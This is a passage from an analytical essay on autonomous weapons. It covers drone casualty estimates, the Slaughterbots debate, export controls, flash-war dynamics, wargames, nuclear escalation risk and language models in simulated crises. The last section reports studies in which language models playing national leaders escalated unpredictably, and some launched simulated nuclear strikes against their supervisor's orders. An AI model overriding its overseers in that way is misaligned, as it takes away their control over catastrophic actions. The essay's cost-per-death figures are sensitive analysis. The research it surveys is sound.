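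Ukraine's own claims about Russian casualties suggest far fewer deaths per drone. General Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander-in-chief, said that Ukrainian drones struck 66,500 targets and killed or wounded 18,159 Russian troops in September 2025. Ukrinform's *Over 66,000 enemy targets in September* attributes 39,200 of the strikes to drones that blow themselves up. If 15 per cent of such drones hit something, Ukraine launched about 260,000 of them that month. Even if these drones caused every casualty, they killed or wounded about 7 troops per 100 drones launched. If a third of those troops died, the drones caused between two and three deaths per 100 launched.

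This is a rough check on one side's claims. Many of the drones were aimed at vehicles and guns, and the soldiers were dispersed, dug in and expecting attack, so drones would kill a larger share of unprotected civilians. Still, the check makes 5 per cent a reasonable middle value rather than a pessimistic one.

Defences as effective as Ukraine's would raise the estimated cost per death only about fourfold. Syrskyi put the effectiveness of Ukraine's air defence at about 74 per cent in the same month, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces strike 70 Russian military-industrial facilities in September*. If defenders stopped 74 per cent of Aguirre's $100 drones and half of the rest killed someone, the cost per death would rise from $400 to about $1,540. Defenders would have to stop 99 per cent to raise it a hundredfold. *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability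 shortfalls* (Petrov, 2026) reports that interception has since improved. But these results are for long-range drones and missiles, and Ukraine has had years of practice. Most cities have no defence against small drones.

The security researcher Nicholas Weaver wants governments to fund work on city defences before they are needed. He points out that police can't keep secret military equipment in the back of their cars, so cities need systems that ordinary officers can own and use. He suggests that governments give out many small research grants and that the Department of Homeland Security turn the promising ideas into products.

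Of Aguirre's assumptions, the one about production has gained the most support. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of that year's total. Breaking Defense reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted the share to reach at least half in 2025, or about a million drones. A defence source told Janes (2026) that by September 2026 Ukrainian forces had used more than 10,000 drones of a single type, the Hornet, in three months, and that most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 kilometres and can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, though the source didn't say how often a person confirmed the target first.

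### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, released the short film *Slaughterbots*. They showed it at the Geneva talks, and millions of people have since watched it. In the film, a company presents palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill with a small explosive charge, and boasts that $25 million worth could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

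Scharre replied a month later in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), on the website of CNAS, the Washington think tank where he worked. He called the film effective propaganda but "very much science fiction". He argued that it depends on four assumptions, which Mind Matters (2018) quotes: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He considered these questionable at best. He wrote that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film, and that layered defences would deal with any that blasted holes for the others.

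He also doubted that a ban would help, because terrorists could already build crude robotic weapons from commercial parts and a treaty wouldn't stop them. He thought a treaty might not even cover the drones in the film, because they select their targets quite accurately.

Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied to Scharre in January 2018, arguing that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They said the history of arms control contradicted his claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive, and they called it wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

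Nearly nine years later, the evidence is mixed. Governments now mass-produce small attack drones by the million, though they make them to destroy vehicles and kill soldiers, not to depopulate cities. Nets work against small drones, and both armies in Ukraine have hung them over roads, but a city can't cover every street and playground. Jamming, the cheapest defence against piloted drones, doesn't work against drones that have no radio link.

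Scharre has been right about terrorists so far, since no group has carried out anything like the attacks in the film. Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that, according to colleagues who work on drones, students could build a weapon as a class project that would kill a chosen person. That may well be true, but building 200,000 of them would take a production line, which students don't have. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own nerve gas plant, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people.

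A treaty banning autonomous weapons could stop companies from openly manufacturing and selling anti-personnel drones in bulk, though, as Scharre says, it wouldn't stop someone from assembling a few drones in a garage. Without bulk production, terrorists would have no cheap weapon to steal or buy.

### Are they weapons of mass destruction?

Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger* reports Russell's suggestion that a single person could kill many thousands with tiny anti-personnel robots. Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths without needing much support, such as an army to command. Large numbers of anti-personnel drones would meet this definition, but guns and tanks don't, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in line with the number of people using them.

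Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who studies drone swarms, reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that a swarm of armed drones that move and choose targets by themselves could exceed any number of deaths that counts as "mass" if it had enough drones. He also argues that such swarms can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Larger swarms are harder for people to control, so the drones have to identify targets alone, and he doubts that software will be good enough at this in the near future, if ever.

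Kallenborn and Aguirre disagree about how well autonomous weapons can choose their victims. Kallenborn thinks they choose badly and so groups them with poison gas. Aguirre thinks they can be far more selective than gas or a nuclear bomb, and that this makes governments more likely to use them. The weapons would also leave buildings and farmland intact, so an invader could settle the land soon afterwards. Both can be right, because a detector that can't tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one might still be quite good at finding adult men, and that may be all a government planning a massacre needs.

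The first argument against the label "weapon of mass destruction" is that it is vague. Kallenborn himself cites a review that found 20 definitions in use within the American government. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined the term as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effect. No drone attack has come close to that level of destruction. American criminal law defines the term so much more broadly that one drone with a grenade qualifies. Prosecutors charged one of the Boston Marathon bombers with using a weapon of mass destruction, although the bombs killed three people.

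A more substantial objection to calling drones weapons of mass destruction is that a single drone kills only one person or a few. One nuclear warhead can kill 100,000 people, and so can a few hundred bombers with ordinary incendiaries, but people call only the warhead a weapon of mass destruction. Whether 200,000 drones count as one weapon or 200,000 depends on whether the number of weapons or the number of people in charge matters more. Aguirre counts the people in charge, which seems right if the worry is what a small group could do. But the label would then apply to a quantity of drones and not to a type, so an inspector could not identify a weapon of mass destruction by looking at a single drone.

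Kallenborn wants these swarms labeled weapons of mass destruction mainly for the label's effects. Two treaties that keep such weapons out of orbit and off the seabed would cover the swarms, export-control bodies would have to deal with them, and governments would have grounds to respond strongly to their use. He thinks a swarm of 10,000 drones sent against civilians might justify war, but two drones sent against a military base in an existing war probably would not. He also accepts that the harm depends on the circumstances, and that countries might end up hanging nets everywhere to stop drones.

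### Who could get the parts

The parts of an autonomous drone are easy to buy, and export controls mostly don't cover them. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which 35 governments follow, places its strictest controls on systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 member states, covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members added surveillance software in 2013. According to the Hindustan Times, neither regime covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

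Covering them would be difficult. Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin to students, developers and start-up companies. The Insider reports that Nvidia told the New York Times it doesn't sell the modules in Russia, but that resellers offer them widely and it can't track each one. Markings on a module from a Russian S-71M cruise missile showed that Nvidia's supplier made the module in March 2025, after Western governments had imposed sweeping export restrictions on Russia. Ukrainian officials say about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

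Software is even harder to control. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers build on image-recognition programs that anyone can download. Some groups outside governments and arms companies are also making guidance cheaper. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, gives the Ukrainian volunteer group Victory Drones as an example. Operators also need less skill than before. Soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

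Export controls could limit scale even if they can't prevent access. A smuggler can get 200 computers through a few resellers without anyone noticing, but an order for 200,000 would be conspicuous. That many would also cost about $50 million at retail, more than Aguirre's entire budget. Explosives are another obstacle, at least in countries where the police watch who buys the ingredients, but not for an insurgent group that already makes roadside bombs.

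### Armed groups' drones are still piloted

Many armed groups already use attack drones. The monitoring organisation ACLED (2025) counts 469 non-state groups that had used them at least once in the previous five years, including 58 that did so for the first time in 2025. More than 90 per cent of attacks by such groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

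Elsewhere the numbers are smaller but rising fast. ACLED recorded one drone attack in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The defence ministry counted 333 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026), so the increase is more certain than the exact number of attacks. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that researchers attribute 221 drone incidents in Mexico between 2021 and 2025, a little under one a week, to cartels and other criminal groups. In Africa, insurgents carried out nearly 60 drone attacks in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before, according to ADF Magazine. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, has carried out at least 69 drone strikes in Burkina Faso and Mali since 2023, according to Channel Africa's *Jihadist groups expand drone warfare across West Africa*.

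These drones are almost certainly piloted. Insurgents' commercial models cost less than $1,000 and generally fly without significant autonomy, according to BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) describes groups moving from reconnaissance to attacks and includes a Malian rebel video of a drone that a pilot steers through its camera. In Myanmar, commercial parts, freely available instructions and informal knowledge-sharing networks have spread drones quickly, according to *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026). The same networks could spread guidance software, but there is no public evidence that an armed group has used a drone that selects its own targets.

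Reports of "AI drones" in the Sahel are weak evidence of autonomous weapons. An analyst says in Dutch Caribbean News' *Are ‘low-cost, high-impact’ drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat* (2026) that offline AI tools help drones there avoid detection and jamming, but the only tool he names is a language model, which groups also use for training material and press releases. A language model can help someone plan a route or write instructions, but that doesn't make the drone autonomous.

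Even Ukraine, which has far more money and engineers than any insurgent group, finds full autonomy hard to achieve. In Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*, Bondar, the former adviser, says the technology does not yet do what was promised. Armed groups will probably get last-mile guidance first, because companies already sell it as a module. This guidance would make their drones much harder to jam, but each drone would still need a pilot.

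Piloted drones can also kill a great many people. In Sudan they killed at least 2,670 people in 2025, including combatants, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Deaths rose by 600 per cent in a year while attacks rose by 81 per cent, so deaths per attack nearly quadrupled. The main worry in Sudan is the supply of drones. ACLED says Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt provide the army's drone technology, and that its opponents, the Rapid Support Forces, get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. An armed group backed by a government doesn't have to build its own drones, and this would also be true of autonomous ones.

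### Pathogens and malware

An engineered pathogen could kill far more people per attacker than drones could, because it makes copies of itself. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection, at no further cost to the attacker. An attacker using drones needs twice as many to kill twice as many people, and the attack ends when they run out. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years. If one drone in 20 killed a person, causing that many deaths would take 300 million drones, which would cost $300 billion at $1,000 each.

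An attacker who releases a pathogen can't control whom it kills. It could kill the attacker's own family, so it is useful to almost nobody except people who don't care who dies. Drones can target people by appearance, such as a uniform, or by identity, by matching a face to a photograph. This makes them useful to many more people, including a government that wants to kill its opponents.

Drones that select people by identity would be less precise than the film suggests, because false matches add up when targets are rare. If drones searched a city of a million people for 1,000 on a list, found 900 of them and wrongly matched one in every 1,000 of the others, more than half of the people killed would not be on the list. Those deaths might deter a government that cared about them, but they might not deter a terrorist group.

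Malware can infect additional computers at almost no cost to the attacker. In June 2017, Russian military hackers attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, which spread through shared networks to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. The attackers had little control over where it spread, and it also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. NotPetya destroyed data, though, and malware usually kills people only indirectly, for example when a hospital has to turn patients away.

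Once someone has trained a target detector, they can copy it to 200,000 drones for free, as with malware, but they must pay for each airframe and explosive charge, as with ammunition. Every copy will also have the same faults. Defenders can sometimes stop malware remotely, as a British researcher did in May 2017 by registering a web address that the WannaCry program checked before it ran, which halted most of its spread. Defenders can't switch off drones that way if the drones have no radio link, but the police can seize a warehouse full of them before anyone launches one.

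## When autonomous weapons make war likelier or larger

A war that autonomous drones made easier to start or harder to contain could kill far more people than a single drone attack. Autonomous weapons can make wars more frequent only if some government has been holding back partly to protect its own soldiers, and the weapons let it get what it wants without sending them. They can make a war larger only if two armed sides are already in contact, and something the weapons do leads one side to respond more forcefully, or in more places, than it otherwise would. This widening is called escalation, whether or not anyone intends it.

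Autonomous weapons can make states more willing to start wars without making escalation more likely, or the reverse. A large state might invade a weak neighbour more readily and never face escalation, because the neighbour can't hit back. Two cautious rivals might want peace and still be drawn into war by a clash between their autonomous weapons.

### Wars that cost the attacker few soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent. Their argument has roughly this form:

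1. Governments hold back from some wars because their own soldiers would die.
2. Autonomous weapons let a government fight with fewer deaths among its own soldiers.
3. So governments will hold back less, and more wars will start.

The conclusion also rests on an unstated assumption that no other restraint on governments is strong enough to compensate. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect the effect to depend on the opponent. A government invading a much weaker country would face less anger at home, while equally matched powers would have more small clashes, any of which could escalate.

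The classic evidence for the first premise comes from the political scientist John Mueller, who found in American polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars that support fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, a government loses as much support when casualties rise from 100 to 1,000 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so machines would have to prevent most casualties to make a large political difference. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites, in a footnote, later research suggesting that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties.

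The premise is also weaker for governments that don't depend on voters. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties. But hundreds of thousands of men left the country after it began calling up reservists in September 2022, and it has since relied mostly on volunteers, whom it pays very well. Even an authoritarian government would find it politically convenient to use machines in place of soldiers.

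Remotely piloted drones provide more direct evidence. Lin-Greenberg cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. The United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, but rarely risked sending soldiers there. This supports the claim that governments use force more often when they have no crew to lose, but not that they start more wars, since the strikes never led to a war between the two countries. Invaders usually want to hold territory, and aircraft can't govern it. Ukraine says it captured a Russian position in 2026 with only drones and ground robots, but policing a city of hostile civilians is much harder.

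Governments can already fight with very few losses. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, using mostly crewed aircraft, and lost nobody in combat. Autonomy therefore adds little to air power and piloted drones against a weak enemy. It adds more against an enemy that jams radio links, or in a war that needs more drones than an army has pilots.

The financial cost of war would still restrain a government that had no soldiers to lose, though less than it does now. According to Lin-Greenberg, a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million and a similarly capable Predator drone costs just over $4 million. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the maker of the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed combat jet, prices it at $2 million to $5 million. An air force that lost 1,000 Valkyries a month would spend $2 billion to $5 billion a month replacing them. That is expensive, but a rich country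 could afford it for some time, and voters object less to a budget deficit than to soldiers' deaths.

Fear of retaliation also restrains governments. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect that countries without autonomous weapons would turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because they could no longer hurt an invader by killing its soldiers. The invader's leaders may decide not to invade if they foresee this, but if they don't, some of the deaths will shift from their soldiers to their civilians.

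Deterrence between nuclear powers hardly depends on whether an attacker would send soldiers or machines, because it could lose its cities either way. Defenders can also buy drones, which Ukraine has used to hold off a larger army. A government that expects its invasion to fail has less reason to start one, even if few of its soldiers would die.

The argument that leaders go to war more readily when fewer of their own soldiers will die is therefore convincing for a strong state that wants to attack a weak one, if the weak state has few drones, no nuclear weapons and no way to strike back. It is much weaker in other cases. It may also apply better to ending wars than to starting them. The United States decided to leave Somalia after 18 of its soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, but it might have kept a force of machines there for years.

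Simmons-Edler and colleagues would require armies to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield alongside autonomous weapons. This follows from their argument, but a government would have to risk its soldiers' lives to keep itself reluctant to go to war. Few generals, and even fewer soldiers' parents, would agree to that.

### How a flash war could happen

Scharre uses the term "flash war" for a conflict in which automated weapons react to each other faster than leaders can follow, much as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports the idea as other writers' prediction, and no flash war is known to have happened.

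Suppose two rival navies send uncrewed patrol boats into the same strait, each programmed to fire if attacked. A sensor on one boat mistakes a signal flare for a missile, and the boat shoots. The other side's boat shoots back and alerts nearby boats, which attack too. Each headquarters then sees on its screens that the enemy is firing at its boats.

Whether this grows depends on how many new attacks each attack provokes on average, *g*. If *g* is less than 1, the exchange dies out, and one mistaken shot leads to a total of

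1 / (1 − *g*)

attacks, counting the first. That is 2 attacks if *g* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If *g* is 2, the number of attacks doubles in every round. With ten seconds to a round, the boats would make 1,024 attacks in the tenth round, less than two minutes after the mistake, unless they ran out of ammunition or targets first.

Speed affects whether anyone can step in before the damage is serious, but it doesn't make the exchange grow. A rule that keeps *g* below 1, such as returning fire once and only at the boat that fired, would end the exchange even at full speed.

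One navy can sometimes keep an exchange of attacks from growing without the other's agreement. If each attack by navy A provokes 1.5 attacks by navy B, and each attack by B provokes 0.5 by A, the exchange shrinks by a quarter with every full cycle, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. But navy A would be firing back only once for every two attacks it received, and it might lose its boats. Each navy therefore has a military reason to set its boats to respond more aggressively, although both would be safer if neither did.

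Even a fierce exchange of fire between autonomous boats becomes a war only if leaders decide to continue it, and they would have to decide with little information. If one government truthfully explained that its software had malfunctioned, the other couldn't check the software and might suspect that the first shot was meant to test its defences.

Leaders have handled such an accident well at least once. In March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that crashed in Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons. India admitted the mistake two days later, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back. It helped that India had launched only one missile, which carried no warhead and killed nobody. A flash war would involve hundreds of attacks, and perhaps many deaths, before anyone could call the other side.

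Governments could make the first mistaken shot less likely by agreeing on how uncrewed vehicles should behave near each other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a similar agreement for their warships in 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres. Breaking Defense reports that a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, led to a call for Washington to lead on such rules before American and Chinese drones become common in the Pacific.

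### RAND's wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a wargame on this danger for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, which Wong describes in the RAND interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China is the dominant power in East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions that fast.

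Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account of the wargame. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised Chinese forces, but this made little difference because the carrier was so old-fashioned. American and Japanese warships then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. The ships had their missile defences on fully autonomous settings, and China only watched.

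Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China moved to unrestricted submarine warfare to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then decided China had gone too far, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first people to die in the game.

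China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets around the islands. The fleets suffered some damage and casualties, the allies pulled them out of missile range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers if the game had continued. Wong and her colleagues had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy only each other without anyone caring much, but she says in the interview that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

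According to RAND's own summary, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the Sasakawa account, though, the decisive steps look slower and more dependent on human decisions than a flash war would be. The Americans misread an odd order from an AI, and both sides treated attacks on uncrewed targets as minor. Together, those attacks brought submarine hunters and a crewed submarine into the same waters, and people then chose to sink the submarine.

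RAND judged the danger lowest when people make the decisions and mostly machines are in the line of fire, since people can pause and the losses hurt less. It judged the danger highest when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In RAND's wargame, the United States and Japan were close to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the safer arrangement left the allies reacting to China's moves, which might tempt a real government to copy China.

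The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. Players changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve, as the allies did with their missile defences. A real enemy might not notice a change in software, or believe an announcement about it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

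A single wargame can show that a course of events is possible and reveal mistakes that planners hadn't thought of, but it can't show how likely those events are. If a game is played once and escalates, the result is statistically compatible with any true escalation rate from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The researchers also had no matching game with crewed forces, so they couldn't tell whether the machines made the outcome worse. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, contrasts exploratory games with analytic ones, which control the variables and repeat the game often enough to test a hypothesis. RAND called its report exploratory, and the Sasakawa Peace Foundation cautions that a wargame's result depends on who plays it.

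### Losing a machine and losing a crew

Governments may also be less likely to retaliate for a lost machine than for a lost crew, so autonomous weapons could keep some crises from escalating. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, calls this "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that a government that loses a drone has suffered less, so it has less need to hit back to weaken the enemy or protect its reputation. Its leaders are also less angry, and angry people take more risks. A government can also keep quiet about a lost drone much more easily than about a captured pilot.

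In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone on its border with Syria, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet on the same border, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is unusually close, though the jet was also more valuable and was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in two months.

In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone worth $130 million. The World (2022) credits the absence of a crew with keeping this from starting a broader war. President Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and that a crew would have made a big difference. Still, he had approved strikes on Iran and, by his own account, called them off at the last moment when he heard that about 150 people might die. Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States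 blamed an Iranian-backed militia, bombed it, and within days killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

To test the idea, Lin-Greenberg recruited national security professionals for several wargames in which an American military aircraft was shot down. He randomly assigned groups to hear either that the aircraft had a crew or that it was a drone, and kept everything else the same. As he reported in War on the Rocks, the groups that lost a drone escalated less. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

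This is better evidence than the RAND game because the comparison isolates the effect of the crew. But Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. It also reports that some participants chose a crewed bomber over a similar uncrewed one because it showed "skin in the game" and many teams asked to send both.

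Lin-Greenberg's result depends on whether people were in the target, not on who or what fired. Losing a ship with 200 sailors aboard is no easier for a country to forgive when an autonomous weapon sank it. His findings therefore suggest restraint when machines attack machines, as in the first half of the RAND game, but give no reason to expect it in the second half.

Lin-Greenberg also accepts that drones make the use of force more frequent. In his book, he writes that they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to Space Daily. Drones make a major war less likely overall only if the risk of escalation per incident falls by a larger factor than the number of incidents rises. Suppose rivals have 100 incidents involving crewed aircraft and 2 per cent of them lead to war, for an average of two wars. If they use drones and have 300 incidents, they will average three wars if 1 per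 cent escalate, but only 1.5 if 0.5 per cent do. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### Expected deaths

Aguirre argues that even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war would outweigh all the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons could save. Suppose a war between human armies would kill *N* soldiers, and there is a chance *P*ₙ that it, or a related war, turns into a nuclear exchange that kills *M* people. If machines replaced all the soldiers, nobody would die in the original fighting, but the chance of a nuclear exchange would become *P*ᵧ. The expected deaths are

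human forces: *N* + *P*ₙ*M*

autonomous forces: *P*ᵧ*M*

Replacing the soldiers costs lives on average if the second number is larger than the first, which happens when

*P*ᵧ − *P*ₙ > *N* / *M*.

If *N* is 50,000 soldiers and *M* is a billion people killed in a nuclear war, *N*/*M* is 0.00005, or 0.005 percentage points. One extra nuclear war per 20,000 such conflicts would cancel out the benefit.

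Aguirre gives the difference in deaths as (*P*ᵧ − *P*ₙ)(*M* − *N*), but his own expressions give (*P*ᵧ − *P*ₙ)*M* − *N*. His formula implies that replacing the soldiers increases deaths as soon as *P*ᵧ is even slightly above *P*ₙ. If the two are equal, his formula shows no difference in deaths, while the correct one shows 50,000 lives saved. The error hardly affects his conclusion when *M* is a billion, because a tiny rise in risk would be enough to outweigh those 50,000 lives. But if the worst outcome were a conventional war that killed a million people, the risk would have to rise by 5 percentage points to outweigh them, and the error would matter a great deal.

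The formulas cover only escalation, but a similar calculation works for starting wars. Suppose machines make wars *k* times as frequent without changing the chance *P* that each one turns nuclear. Replacing the soldiers then costs lives when

*k* > 1 + *N* / (*PM*).

The less often wars turn nuclear, the more wars autonomous weapons would have to cause to add the same risk of nuclear war. If one war in 1,000 turned nuclear, 5 per cent more wars would be enough. If one in 100,000 did, wars would have to become more than six times as frequent.

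Aguirre's conclusion depends on *P*ᵧ being higher than *P*ₙ, and none of this shows that it is. He raises the chance of nuclear war by a tenth to illustrate the stakes, but he doesn't derive the increase from anything. If Lin-Greenberg is right about restraint and the number of incidents doesn't rise too much, *P*ᵧ could be lower than *P*ₙ, and the same arithmetic would then favour the weapons just as strongly. No historical record could reveal a difference of one in 20,000 either way, so the argument has to rest on how a war with autonomous weapons could turn nuclear.

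### Conditions for nuclear danger

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, doubt that autonomous weapons alone will cause a global catastrophe in the near term, given their cost and the limits on how many can be made. They define such a catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions, over a period of minutes to several years. They consider AI combined with nuclear weapons significantly more dangerous.

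Most nuclear powers rely on being able to strike back after an attack, so autonomous weapons become a nuclear danger when they threaten that ability. A government that expects to lose its missiles may launch them early. It might also move them out of their bases or let junior officers fire them, and both steps make accidents and misunderstandings more likely.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find, but large numbers of uncrewed vessels could in theory follow them for weeks. An attacker would have to find almost all of an enemy's submarines at once to disarm it. If a country has four missile submarines at sea and the trackers have an independent 50 per cent chance of following each, they will be following all four only 6 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, that rises to about 66 per cent. The submarines' owner doesn't know how well the trackers work, so it could panic even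 if they don't work.

Missile launchers that move by road also depend on hiding, and drones that search a wide area without a pilot could make them easier to find. Attacks on warning radars are also dangerous, because a country that has lost a radar can't tell whether the attacker wanted to blind it before launching missiles.

Ukrainian drones have already hit targets of this kind. Long-range drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024, and drones smuggled into Russia destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons in June 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine allowed it to do so after attacks that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. Its restraint is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had no reason to think that a disarming strike was coming. Russia might have interpreted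 the same attacks quite differently if they had come from the United States.

A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a leader also has less than that to decide how to respond. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. If drones had been hitting Soviet radars that night, he would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

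A smaller war could also lead to a nuclear crisis between great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this route into steps: great powers join the war on opposite sides, the fighting pushes them towards a direct clash, and leaders fail to defuse it. They multiply the chances of these steps to estimate how likely each smaller war is to escalate this way. No such war led to a great-power war during the Cold War, which they attribute to direct communication, decisions that could take hours, patrons with some freedom to restrain their allies, and limits that both sides understood. They think it somewhat likely that AI will make this route more dangerous, partly because autonomous systems leave less time for decisions. They do not estimate how much the danger will increase.

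Some invented figures show how sensitive the last step is. Suppose great powers take opposite sides in 10 per cent of smaller wars, a direct clash threatens in 10 per cent of those, and leaders defuse 90 per cent of the threats. The chance of a great-power war is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent for each smaller war. If shorter decision times meant that leaders defused only 80 per cent, the chance would double to 0.2 per cent. Even if only one in 20 great-power wars turned nuclear, that increase would add 0.005 percentage points to the chance of nuclear war, which is the threshold in the 50,000-soldier example.

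Autonomy can also make a country's ability to strike back more secure. RAND (2020) discusses Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour. Because communicating under water is difficult, it would find its own way past defences. A government that is sure such a drone would survive an attack has less reason to launch its missiles early. But the difficulty of communicating would also make it hard to call the drone back after a false alarm.

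### Language models in simulated crises

Some experiments test how language models behave when researchers ask them to play national leaders or their advisers. Newspapers sometimes cite these experiments as evidence that AI weapons would start a nuclear war, but the experiments do not test that.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known wargame simulation with language models, which is summarised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Five models made foreign and military policy for imaginary countries, and another model described the consequences of each decision. Their options ranged from messages and trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. All five escalated at the start to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly and without any obvious pattern. They chose peaceful actions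 more often than escalatory ones, but most of them occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike.

Newer models have done no better in such tests. Fujimoto and Benz report similar results from a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in most of the games.

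These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch, and not to accept its advice in a crisis without checking it. They provide very little evidence about autonomous weapons. The software in an attack drone compares camera images with a target profile. It doesn't read diplomatic messages or choose between an invasion and a trade deal. A patrol boat following a few fixed rules could start a flash war without a language model, and a president whose country has no autonomous weapons could still get terrible advice from one.

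The simulations also can't show how a model would compare with the people it might replace unless people play the same game. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game with an AI version and a human version of the American National Security Council, which advises the president. The human council decided not to use force to defend two small Taiwanese-held island groups, but it planned to escort ships through China's blockade and told China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. The team playing China was more willing to move aggressively against the AI council than against the human one. Americans played the Chinese side, so this may reflect how Americans imagine Chinese officers would react to a machine.

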